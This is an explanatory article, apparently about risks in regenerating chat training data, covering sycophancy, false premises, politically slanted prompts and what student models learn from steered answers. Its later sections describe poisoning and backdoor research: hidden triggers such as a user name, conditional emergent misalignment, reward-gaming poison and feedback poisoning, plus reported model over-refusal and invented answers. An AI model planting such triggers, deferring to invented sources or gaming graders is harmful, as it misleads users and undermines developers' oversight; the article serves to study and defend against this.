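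On a matched set of 1,024 questions, the source note raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 79.6. The user's claim of expertise lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 3.1 points and raised Grok 4.20's by 0.8. But in Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3.1, the user's claim had roughly 85% and 75% of the source note's effect. A developer who tests a regenerator only by having users disagree with it could therefore miss most of the problem.

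The two kinds of deference also seem partly separate inside the models. Researchers can estimate a "direction" for a note by comparing a model's internal activity with and without the note, and then subtract that direction. In Qwen3.5, subtracting the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Subtracting the user direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6. The separation is less clear in OLMo 3.1, where subtracting the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as subtracting the user direction did.

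Anyone who writes a prompt can invent a source, and a regenerator without search cannot look it up. Sathyanathan and colleagues' stronger queries also appealed to credible sources or wide acceptance, so some of the agreement they measured may be deference to evidence the prompt only claimed to have.

Tentative claims do much less damage. Among the open-weight models that Kumar and Chopra tested, the most hedged note always overturned the fewest answers. *SemVerBench* (2026), a benchmark on the rules for matching software versions, also found that hedged wrong hints had little effect. On 61 hard questions, such a hint typically changed no more than two answers, while a hedged correct hint raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy from 67% to 97%. Models already tended to get these questions wrong, so a bad hint had fewer correct answers to overturn. The questions also have answers that a model can work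 out, unlike many questions about history or medicine.

### Which models catch false premises

Some models accept false premises without any pressure. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited Apple's on-device model, which has roughly 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. They asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as asking about a property of something that doesn't exist, and it invented an answer to 69.1% of them. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so a developer who tested only for needless refusals on similar questions would have found almost nothing wrong. It did, however, refuse 18.4% of harmless requests to summarise a text.

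Small size doesn't explain the result. On the same 110 questions, the rate was 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B, although those models ran on a different system. The grader searched for set phrases used to decline or challenge a question, so it may have missed a few corrections that were worded unusually.

Larger models have improved, though not evenly. BullshitBench asks models 100 nonsense questions. Three judge models then rate each response as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance, according to Steel, which hosts a leaderboard for the benchmark. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted at least half of such prompts. Late that year, Claude models began pushing back more than 70% of the time. Arena, a platform that compares AI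 models, found the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series far ahead of all competitors and suspects that specific training choices explain the lead.

Arena also found that extended reasoning made most other model families worse at spotting nonsense. In the presupposition study, by contrast, it modestly helped with false claims. The different kinds of question may explain this. A model that reasons about the Sphinx can recall a fact that contradicts the premise. With a nonsense question, there is no such fact to recall, and more reasoning gives the model more chances to find a meaning in it.

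*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly to 80.0% of questions with false premises and Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.0%. Anthropic later found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though its replies were slightly more often discouraging or moralising. In about 4,100 simulated investigations, Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic than its earlier models. That measure covers unprompted praise, agreement and apology, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean the model accepts fewer false premises. On factual questions it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones.

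### The cost of checking every premise

One remedy is to tell the regenerator to check each question's premises before answering, but a model that checks badly will also "correct" true premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested premise-checking on four sets of questions, using methods that ranged from a simple instruction to a pipeline that lists and fact-checks each question's premises. In nearly every setting, the methods that did better on questions with false premises did worse on ordinary questions.

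Fact-checking was the weak point, especially in medicine. Cancer-Myth is a set of questions about cancer, written by a model and verified by experts, and many of the questions assume something false. Models that simply answered the questions rarely challenged the false premises. But when Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash individual premises to judge, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones and accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Web search didn't help. Qwen2.5-7B, given all the available reference passages, rejected every false premise but accepted just 8 of the true ones, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only false premises.

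On simple facts from Wikidata, a public database, Gemini accepted 74% of true premises, and 76% with web search. Premise checking therefore does less harm for general knowledge than for medicine, although the model still rejected about a quarter of the true general-knowledge premises.

The cost matters because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat by hand and found false premises in about 13%. With F as a method's average score on questions with false premises and T as its average on ordinary ones, both on a five-point scale, the expected score is

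0.13 F + 0.87 T.

Gaining one point on false premises therefore makes up for losing only 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15, of a point on ordinary questions. By this measure, answering directly with no premise check beat every remedy tested. The 13% is a rough estimate from a sample of 100, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The formula also gives equal weight to needless corrections and accepted falsehoods, which a developer cleaning a dataset may reasonably disagree with.

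In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found the same problem with real questions from Reddit. When prompted to check premises, the model challenged 57% of the sound questions. The share of its challenges that were justified tripled when Wagner applied the prompt only to questions flagged as suspect by a detector trained on the model's internal activity. A developer without access to the model's internals could limit checking to subjects where the checker has proved reliable, or rewrite doubtful premises before generation.

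### Why these errors survive in a regenerated dataset

False premises are far more common in ordinary user questions than jailbreaks are. If 13% of a pool's questions contain a false premise and the regenerator accepts 30% of those, about 4% of the answers will repeat or build on something false, even without an attacker. Known jailbreaks account for about 1% of WildChat's conversations, and a good regenerator refuses most of them. The 30% is an assumption, since real users' mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than the claims in these tests.

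These wrong answers are also hard to find afterwards. A safety classifier checks for content such as violence, weapons or abuse, and a confident paragraph about the east bank of the Nile contains none of it. The regenerator's own confidence is also a poor guide. In Wagner's tests on the Reddit questions, it scored 0.49 to 0.58 at separating false premises from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pandey and colleagues compared right and wrong answers among 3,019 of the Apple model's confident short answers, using 15 visible features, including length, hedging and readability. A classifier based on those features scored 0.55 on the same scale.

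A developer who knows that an old chat log contains GPT-3.5's answers has reason to check them, but may skip that check once a vetted model has regenerated them. The premise checks can also add errors, when the regenerating model tells a user that something true is false.

Ordinary users make mistakes about many different subjects, so few of them will repeat the same falsehood. An attacker, however, can put one false premise into thousands of questions, credit it to a plausible source each time and ask for a confident explanation. Because the questions are worded differently, removing duplicate prompts wouldn't catch them.

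## How do loaded prompts and one-sided questions slant a dataset?

A prompt can slant training data without containing a false statement. "Should the city protect tenants from greedy landlords?" and "Should the city let politicians fix prices?" are both questions about rent control, but the first is worded to favor it and the second to oppose it. If the trusted model adopts the slant of each question, its answers will add that slant to the training data.

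Questions can also slant a dataset by focusing on one side of an issue. Suppose a pool contains hundreds of questions about the benefits of rent control and almost none about its drawbacks. Even if the regenerator answers every question accurately, the dataset will still favor rent control.

Researchers have studied the effect of wording mostly by questioning models directly. Their results indicate what a regenerator might write, but they did not train a student on the answers in these experiments.

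### Loaded words and premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured ideological mimicry, their term for a model's shift towards the political position that a prompt signals. They tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one test they wrote two versions of each question, changing only the contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another they built in an assumption that favoured one side, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. In a third they kept the question fixed and added a short biography of the user.

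The models' answers were placed on a five-point scale. The table gives the gap between answers to the two opposing versions, from the least to the most affected model.

| What changed | Answer format | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | Multiple choice | 0.51–1.55 | 0.16–1.01 |
| Contested terms | Free text | 0.27–0.92 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Premise | Multiple choice | 0.37–1.26 | 0.34–0.92 |
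| Premise | Free text | 1.02–2.21 | 0.70–1.79 |
| User's stated ideology | Multiple choice | 0.83–1.48 | 0.61–0.68 |

The free-text rows are closest to a regenerated chat dataset. In those rows, contested terms changed how strongly a model supported a side far more often than they changed which side it took. They reversed the side in 9.8% of pairs for open-weight models and 1.2% for closed ones. A reader checking single answers would probably miss most of the changes in strength.

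Premises had a larger effect in free text, but part of that effect is legitimate. The two versions were separately written questions, and an answer to a question about strained services should discuss strained services. Topic also mattered, with contested terms moving answers by about 1.1 points on Gaza and only 0.28 on immigration.

### Who seems to be asking

A single sentence about the user can shift a model's answers more than most wording does. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on 500 strongly partisan survey questions. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when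 the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model's default answers already reflect a guess about who is asking. They asked each model which answer the person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when the person stated no identity, and 87% of the time when the person claimed to be progressive. When asked who the person probably was, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. If this argument is right, a standard political audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to the kind of person it assumes is running the audit.

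The evidence is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. A model's report about the asker may not reflect what shapes its answers, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, and a model that leans left for other reasons might also describe its users as left-leaning. Either way, an audit score poorly predicts how a regenerator will answer a pool of real prompts. The same model could write left-leaning answers for one pool and conservative answers for another whose writers present themselves as conservatives.

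A prompt can shift a model's political answers without containing a political label. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 invented personas. Themes in the persona descriptions were associated with consistent political shifts, even when no political label was added. The personas came from PersonaHub, a collection that developers widely use to generate synthetic data, so a prompt built from one may introduce a political slant that nobody intended. Basic demographics seem to matter less. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found only small, inconsistent effects from a user's race, gender, age and education.

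In ordinary use, weak cues about a user's politics slant a model's answers only slightly. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 American users, who sent identical questions through their own accounts just before the November midterms. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The answers differed mostly in emphasis, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. A regeneration run normally has no such memory, so the cues have to be in the prompt.

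### Examples and arguments inside the prompt

Sample answers in a prompt can also slant a model's answers politically. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) placed one to nine political questions with yes-or-no answers before a test question. The sample answers were either all left-wing or all right-wing. The models' answers shifted in the same direction, and the shift grew with the number of examples. An instruction in the system prompt to take a left or right position had little effect on most models. In a later test that included larger models, two small GPT-5 models shifted clearly, while Llama 3.3 70B barely moved in English.

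Old political conversations may act like those examples when a developer regenerates only the last answer. This is an extrapolation from Bianchi and colleagues, who used one-word answers.

Users also paste in articles and ask what to make of them. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested this by asking nine models neutral questions about 107 disputed issues, political and otherwise. The models received either no arguments or human-written arguments in a balanced set, a three-to-one mix or for one side only. The arguments could change the models' stances on most issues, but they had no effect on some, and a few models moved away from the side the arguments supported. For example, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one.

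Arguments in a prompt can also lead a model to take a side when it would otherwise refuse. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of attempts when the prompt contained no arguments. Its refusal rate on such topics fell sharply when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. These results come from 2025 models making forced choices between two positions, so current models writing freely may behave differently.

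### Emotionally charged prompts

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test closer to real conversation, with five prompts on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A grading model scores each response from 0 to 1 on faults such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, amplifying the user's charged language or covering one side more fully.

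OpenAI's models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones, with the most bias on charged liberal prompts. The worst-case bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative identity moved answers about eight times as far as a progressive one. This result and OpenAI's can both be true, because OpenAI scores how far an answer is from an ideal, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel measure how far it moves from the model's usual answer. If the usual answer leans left, a conservative cue can move it a long way and still leave it near the centre.

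Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also measured how far prompts moved answers, but found the opposite asymmetry. Prompts on the side that liberal biographies favoured moved answers 0.74 points from a baseline of survey questions, compared with 0.23 for prompts on the other side. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues mainly changed wording and premises rather than the user's identity, and they used a different baseline. A developer can't predict from these studies which side a given regenerator will favour.

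OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any sign of political bias, partly because few people ask slanted political questions. A pool of 300,000 prompts with the same mix would yield fewer than 30 such responses, but a pool that concentrates on politics could yield many more. Scoring each response separately also can't show whether the choice of questions favors one side.

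### When the pool asks for only one side

In one of OpenAI's test prompts, the user asks for the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico. A good answer lists costs. OpenAI's rubric treats one-sided coverage as a fault only if the user hasn't asked for one side, so an accurate list would pass. A thousand such answers would each pass, even if nobody in the pool had asked about benefits.

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness has a similar limit when applied to a dataset. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for a persuasive essay on each side of a dispute. A grading model decides whether one response is better or the two are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

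Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. In Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

A high score on Anthropic's test means that the regenerator would write about equally good essays for both sides if asked for both. The test always includes prompts for both sides, but a prompt pool may not. If a pool contains 900 prompts for essays supporting rent control and 100 for essays opposing it, even a perfectly even-handed regenerator will write 900 good essays in favor and 100 against.

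A developer can measure this before generating anything. With n₊ as the number of prompts on a topic that request the case for and n₋ as the number that request the case against, the imbalance is

C = (n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋).

This measure runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0.8 for the rent-control pool. The count also has to cover related subjects together, because a pool that asks about one politician's scandals and a rival's achievements would look unremarkable if the developer checked each politician separately.

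Obscure topics are the easiest to slant because few ordinary prompts are about them. A few hundred questions about a minor politician's failures could supply nearly everything a dataset contains about that politician, and each answer could be true.

### Measuring slant with mirrored prompts

For prompts that ask a question rather than request one side's case, a developer can test the regenerator directly. The developer writes two more versions of each prompt, a mirror that makes the same request in the other side's terms and a neutral one. The regenerator answers all three several times, under the system prompt it will use for the real run. A judge model that doesn't see the prompts scores each answer's stance s, here from −2 (firmly against) to +2 (firmly for). The departures from the neutral version are

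d₊ = s(worded for) − s(neutral)

d₋ = s(worded against) − s(neutral).

The gap between them, G = d₊ − d₋, shows how strongly the wording moves the answer. The neutral score cancels out of G, so people who disagree about what counts as neutral can still agree on the gap. If a share p of the pool's prompts on a topic favour the "for" side, the average departure in the dataset is

p·d₊ + (1 − p)·d₋.

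Suppose a regenerator scores 0.2 on neutral questions about rent control, 0.8 when the wording favours it and −0.4 when the wording opposes it. The loaded scores differ from the neutral score by +0.6 and −0.6, and the gap between them is 1.2. Suppose a second regenerator's loaded scores differ from its neutral score by +0.9 and −0.1. The table shows both regenerators with different pools.

| Departures | Pool, for / against | Average departure | Average size, ignoring direction |
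|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 and −0.6 | 50% / 50% | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| +0.6 and −0.6 | 90% / 10% | +0.48 | 0.60 |
| +0.9 and −0.1 | 50% / 50% | +0.40 | 0.50 |
| +0.9 and −0.1 | 10% / 90% | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The first regenerator shifts its answers equally far toward whichever side the prompt favours, so a lopsided pool of prompts produces a clear slant. With a balanced pool, the shifts average to zero, even though every answer is 0.6 points from the neutral one. The second regenerator shifts its answers mostly toward one side, and a pool that leans the other way cancels the effect exactly. A developer who looked only at that average would conclude that the regenerator was sound, then get a slanted dataset from the next pool. Scoring both versions of every prompt with equal weight shows the regenerator's own behaviour, and weighting the scores by the actual pool gives the slant in the dataset.

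Some of the measured gap will be noise, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The Algorithms+Elections Project accounted for this by comparing the difference between answers under different memory settings with the difference between repeated answers under the same setting. The same comparison works for mirrored prompts.

Mirrored questions need careful wording. Bianchi and colleagues reversed their yes-or-no questions so that "yes" meant the conservative position, and most models then shifted in the direction opposite to the one expected. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar questionnaires in training. It is probably safer to keep the underlying question, change its framing and let the model answer in full.

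Refusals need to be counted separately for each side. In the biography test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of prompts, with more failures for conservative users than for liberal ones. Dropping the failures would leave fewer answers written for conservatives, and the stance scores of the remaining answers wouldn't show this imbalance.

The judges are also imperfect. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three, and any two of them agreed 70% to 78% of the time on whether an open-weight model's answer was for, neutral or against, but only 40% to 58% of the time on closed models' answers, which shifted less. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. A developer should therefore rely on averages over many prompts and have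 people read a sample.

### Which baseline counts as neutral

It is appropriate for a model to adapt some answers to the user. A student who asks for a persuasive essay against rent control should get one, and the mirrored prompt should get an essay in favour. Those two essays could differ by 4 points on the −2 to +2 scale with nothing wrong, so requests for one side belong in the count of coverage and in a comparison of quality like Anthropic's. Other cases are harder to judge. A voter who mentions caring most about the cost of living reasonably expects an answer that focuses on prices, even if that emphasis favours one party.

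The neutral version is also open to dispute. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a *Washington Post* test in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. So a regenerator can help both sides equally well on request and still lean one way when nobody specifies a side. Mirrored prompts would miss that lean if the developer treated the model's default answer as the centre.

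Public opinion and users' perceptions offer other baselines. In work described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. But a majority can be wrong about facts, and trust may partly reflect agreement. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible and proposes eight ways to approximate it.

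Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If one side's question rests on a false premise and the other's does not, a regenerator that corrects the error will treat the two sides differently. Removing that difference would make the dataset less accurate.

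## What does a model trained on the steered answers learn?

When a steering prompt works, the dataset gains a bad answer and the prompt that provoked it. A student trained on the pair might learn to give such answers only to similar prompts. It would then respond to a jailbreak with harmful text, and to a question loaded against landlords with an answer biased against them. Or the student might learn a trait, a general disposition that also affects its answers to ordinary questions.

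The difference matters a great deal to ordinary users, most of whom never write a jailbreak. The training objective doesn't determine which outcome occurs, because it covers only the prompts in the dataset. Two student models could fit every prompt-answer pair equally well and still respond differently to a plain version of one of those prompts.

The evidence comes from related set-ups, in which researchers usually planted the bad answers themselves instead of getting a sound model to write them.

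### Inoculation prompting

Some developers use the first possibility as a safeguard. In inoculation prompting, a developer who has to train on flawed responses adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the flaw, then removes it when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to maths questions. The model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

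A second test, closer to a mixed prompt pool, used answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. After training without any added instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

The likely explanation is that the instruction makes the flawed answer less surprising to the student. The loss on a prompt x and answer y is −log P(y | x), so the student learns little when the prompt already makes the answer likely. Suppose a student would give a bad answer with probability 0.9 after a steering prompt and 0.01 after a plain one. The loss on that answer is about 0.1 with the steering prompt and 4.6 with the plain one, so only training with the plain prompt would change the student much.

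For inoculation to work, the prompt has to explain the unwanted trait in the answer. In a test with insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt mentioning hidden errors worked, while a similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that inoculation works better when the prompt draws out the trait more strongly. It also reports that inoculation prompts often failed to get harmful answers from a model before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refused.

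If a steering prompt that drew a bad answer from the regenerator would also draw it from the student, the prompt may accidentally inoculate the student during training. A student that would have refused would learn more from the prompt and answer.

Even the deliberately inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, although they no longer misbehaved much on other subjects. If a developer deletes the steering text after generating the answers, the student trains on bad answers to plain requests. This is the reverse of recontextualization, a defence in which the training prompt encourages worse behaviour than the generation prompt did.

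### Conditional misalignment

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave much more widely, for example by lying or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts reduce it on ordinary tests, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that it can return when a prompt resembles the training data.

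In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The prompts for the 90 included an unusual formatting instruction. When the test prompt contained the same instruction, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers. Adding an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character during training mostly stopped this. But when the test also included the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In some models, an instruction to be funny when role-playing, or one never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back. The effect of a given cue varied widely between training runs.

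In another of their datasets, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. This dataset is closer to a prompt pool, because the text that excuses the bad answer is in the user's message and varies between examples. GPT-4.1 models trained on it almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the same questions had a similar educational framing. With that framing, the figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

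An ordinary subject can serve as the cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues mixed poisonous recipes for fish with safe recipes for other dishes and trained GPT-4o on the result. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none of those from a user bored on a road trip.

A student model trained on steered answers could therefore pass a test made of plain questions and still give harmful or biased answers to users whose wording happens to resemble the steering prompts. The Hitler experiment suggests that this could happen even to users who don't want the steered behavior, such as someone who tells the model to stay out of character.

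The result also depends on which model writes the responses. Dubiński and colleagues had models write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, 11.6% of its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned under the same prompt, compared with 21.6% when it trained on answers from Qwen3-32B. Training on its own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Regenerated datasets usually match the worse case in this comparison, because one model writes the responses and a different model trains on them, as happened with *Olmo 3*.

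Later variants of inoculation have the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token in its inoculation prompts to make ordinary language less likely to set off the behaviour. On tests that resembled the training data, the misalignment rate was 0.21 without a cue, 0.51 with the token and 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox instead. Models often still misbehaved when the prompt negated the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) applies inoculation more selectively and reduces leakage into other prompts, but its models still show the unwanted trait when a user asks for it.

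### Homeopathic learning

Clean data did no harm in those experiments, but it can make a trigger stronger. The main demonstration of this builds on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune the student, another copy of the same model, only on these lists, and it sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too.

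Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, added a trigger to this design, the user name Michael. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user with that name. A format check removed everything except lists of integers, so the training data contained no German words. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote lists for users with other names or no name.

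A student trained on Michael's 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned another name or none. The extra training steps don't explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers.

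With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it was zero when none or all of them were.

The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals from a teacher. In another experiment, the poisoned answers were old bird names from a nineteenth-century book, and the clean answers were names from the same book that are still in use. After training on 600 old names given in answer to requests from Michael, Qwen3-8B adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised that to 71.9%. The judge model that scored the personas was lenient, but the persona remained rare in answers to users with other names.

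The experiment closest to steering prompts used an inoculation prompt as the trigger. In the poisoned examples, an assistant was told that its only goal was to pass the grading script, and it gamed the criteria for low-stakes tasks. In the clean examples, the untrained student answered other tasks of the same kind under a normal assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

After training on only poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned (194 instead of 970), the rate was 15.7%. It stayed at 4.5% under the normal prompt, but rose to 9.5% under a loosely similar instruction that the model had never seen. These figures are each run's highest rate during training, so they lean towards the worst case.

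### Why clean data can help the poison

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael), so the student can fit the data by linking the trait to either one.

Call the contribution of the task t and that of the trigger g, and set the strength of the trait to 1. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and ignoring random noise, the student minimises

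n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where t and g should add up to 1. The constants a and c penalize changes to the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so each one increases the loss when the model attributes the trait to the task.

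Setting the derivatives to zero gives n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)t = c·g, and solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

In the model, a is assumed to be much smaller than c, because a task takes up most of a prompt while a name is one small detail. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. The formula then gives these results.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | Credited to the trigger (g) |
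|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | n/a | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the student associates 0.96 of the trait with the task and almost none with Michael. Ordinary chat questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the trait doesn't appear. In the third row, the task's share drops to about 0.01 and the share for Michael, the trigger, is 0.76, so a chat question that mentions Michael elicits the trait. The last row shows that clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples.

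The researchers compared the internal activity of two students with that of the original model, and the results fit this account. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, activity had shifted slightly towards the pattern for German, whichever name the prompt contained. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift was large for Michael and almost absent for other names.

The formula doesn't explain some results. It predicts that poisoned examples alone never teach the trigger, however many there are, but Gemma-3-4B learned it from about 50,000. It also leaves out how training divides data into batches. With 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned list.

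### How a mixed prompt pool resembles this design

A regenerated chat dataset contains most of what a student model needs to tell steering prompts from ordinary ones. Its ordinary questions provide a large amount of clean data in the same format as the steered questions. Steering prompts often share a feature that ordinary prompts lack, such as a copied jailbreak text, an invented source or the name of an obscure politician.

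The regenerator also writes all the answers, so if it answers plain prompts well and steering prompts badly, the good and bad answers would come from the same model. In a version of the number experiment with a misaligned teacher, the rate of misaligned answers to Michael peaked at 74.6% when that teacher had also written the clean lists, and at 33.6% when the original model had written them.

The clean data has to be similar to the poison for the effect to occur. German answers fell to 0% when general instruction data replaced the clean lists. In the grading-script experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with Alpaca data and 6.0% with maths problems. A broad pool will contain some ordinary prompts that match a given steering prompt and many that don't. The unrelated prompts may not cancel the effect, because the German rate was still 28.4% or 10.4%, down from 33.6%, when Alpaca data replaced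 half of the clean lists.

Other features of a real pool make the attack harder. Steering prompts written by unconnected users have little in common, and removing the name from every prompt ended the effect in all nine settings tested. A politician's name would also be a weaker trigger if ordinary questions mentioned the politician too. The hidden transfer of a trait through numbers requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. That is uncommon in regeneration, though Phantom Transfer turns the same kind of signal into a poisoning attack. Visible traits, like the old bird names, don't require a shared starting model.

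The experiments used small models, and nearly all of the language-model runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning depends on this method. But in one setting, Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma-3-4B's weights and it still learned to answer Michael in German. The habit later disappeared completely in six of the nine runs that trained all the weights, but in none of the nine matching LoRA runs.

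If the analogy holds, a developer can't establish that a suspicious batch of prompts is safe by training a test model on that batch alone, because the trigger may form only after the developer mixes the batch with the rest of the training data.

### Prompts with feedback

An attacker who can also rate answers, as in feedback poisoning, has a simpler method. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied users who control only their prompts and their upvotes or downvotes. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then upvotes the false one when the model picks it.

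The researchers simulated such logs for models with 7 billion parameters, with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000. One target was an invented animal called a wag. In two-option questions, the share of answers that matched the false claim rose from 5% to 51%. It reached 65% when the poisoned prompts also included the question that the attacker wanted to corrupt. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

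The false claim was much less likely to appear when the model wrote freely. When asked what a wag was, the model answered from what it had learned earlier, even after training on sets with up to 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

When the researchers instead trained the model on the same kind of false claim as the answer to a plain question, again with 200 poisoned examples, it repeated the claim in 93% of free answers. The coin-flip wording therefore seems to have mostly limited the false belief to the prompt that produced it, although some of it also appeared in multiple-choice answers.

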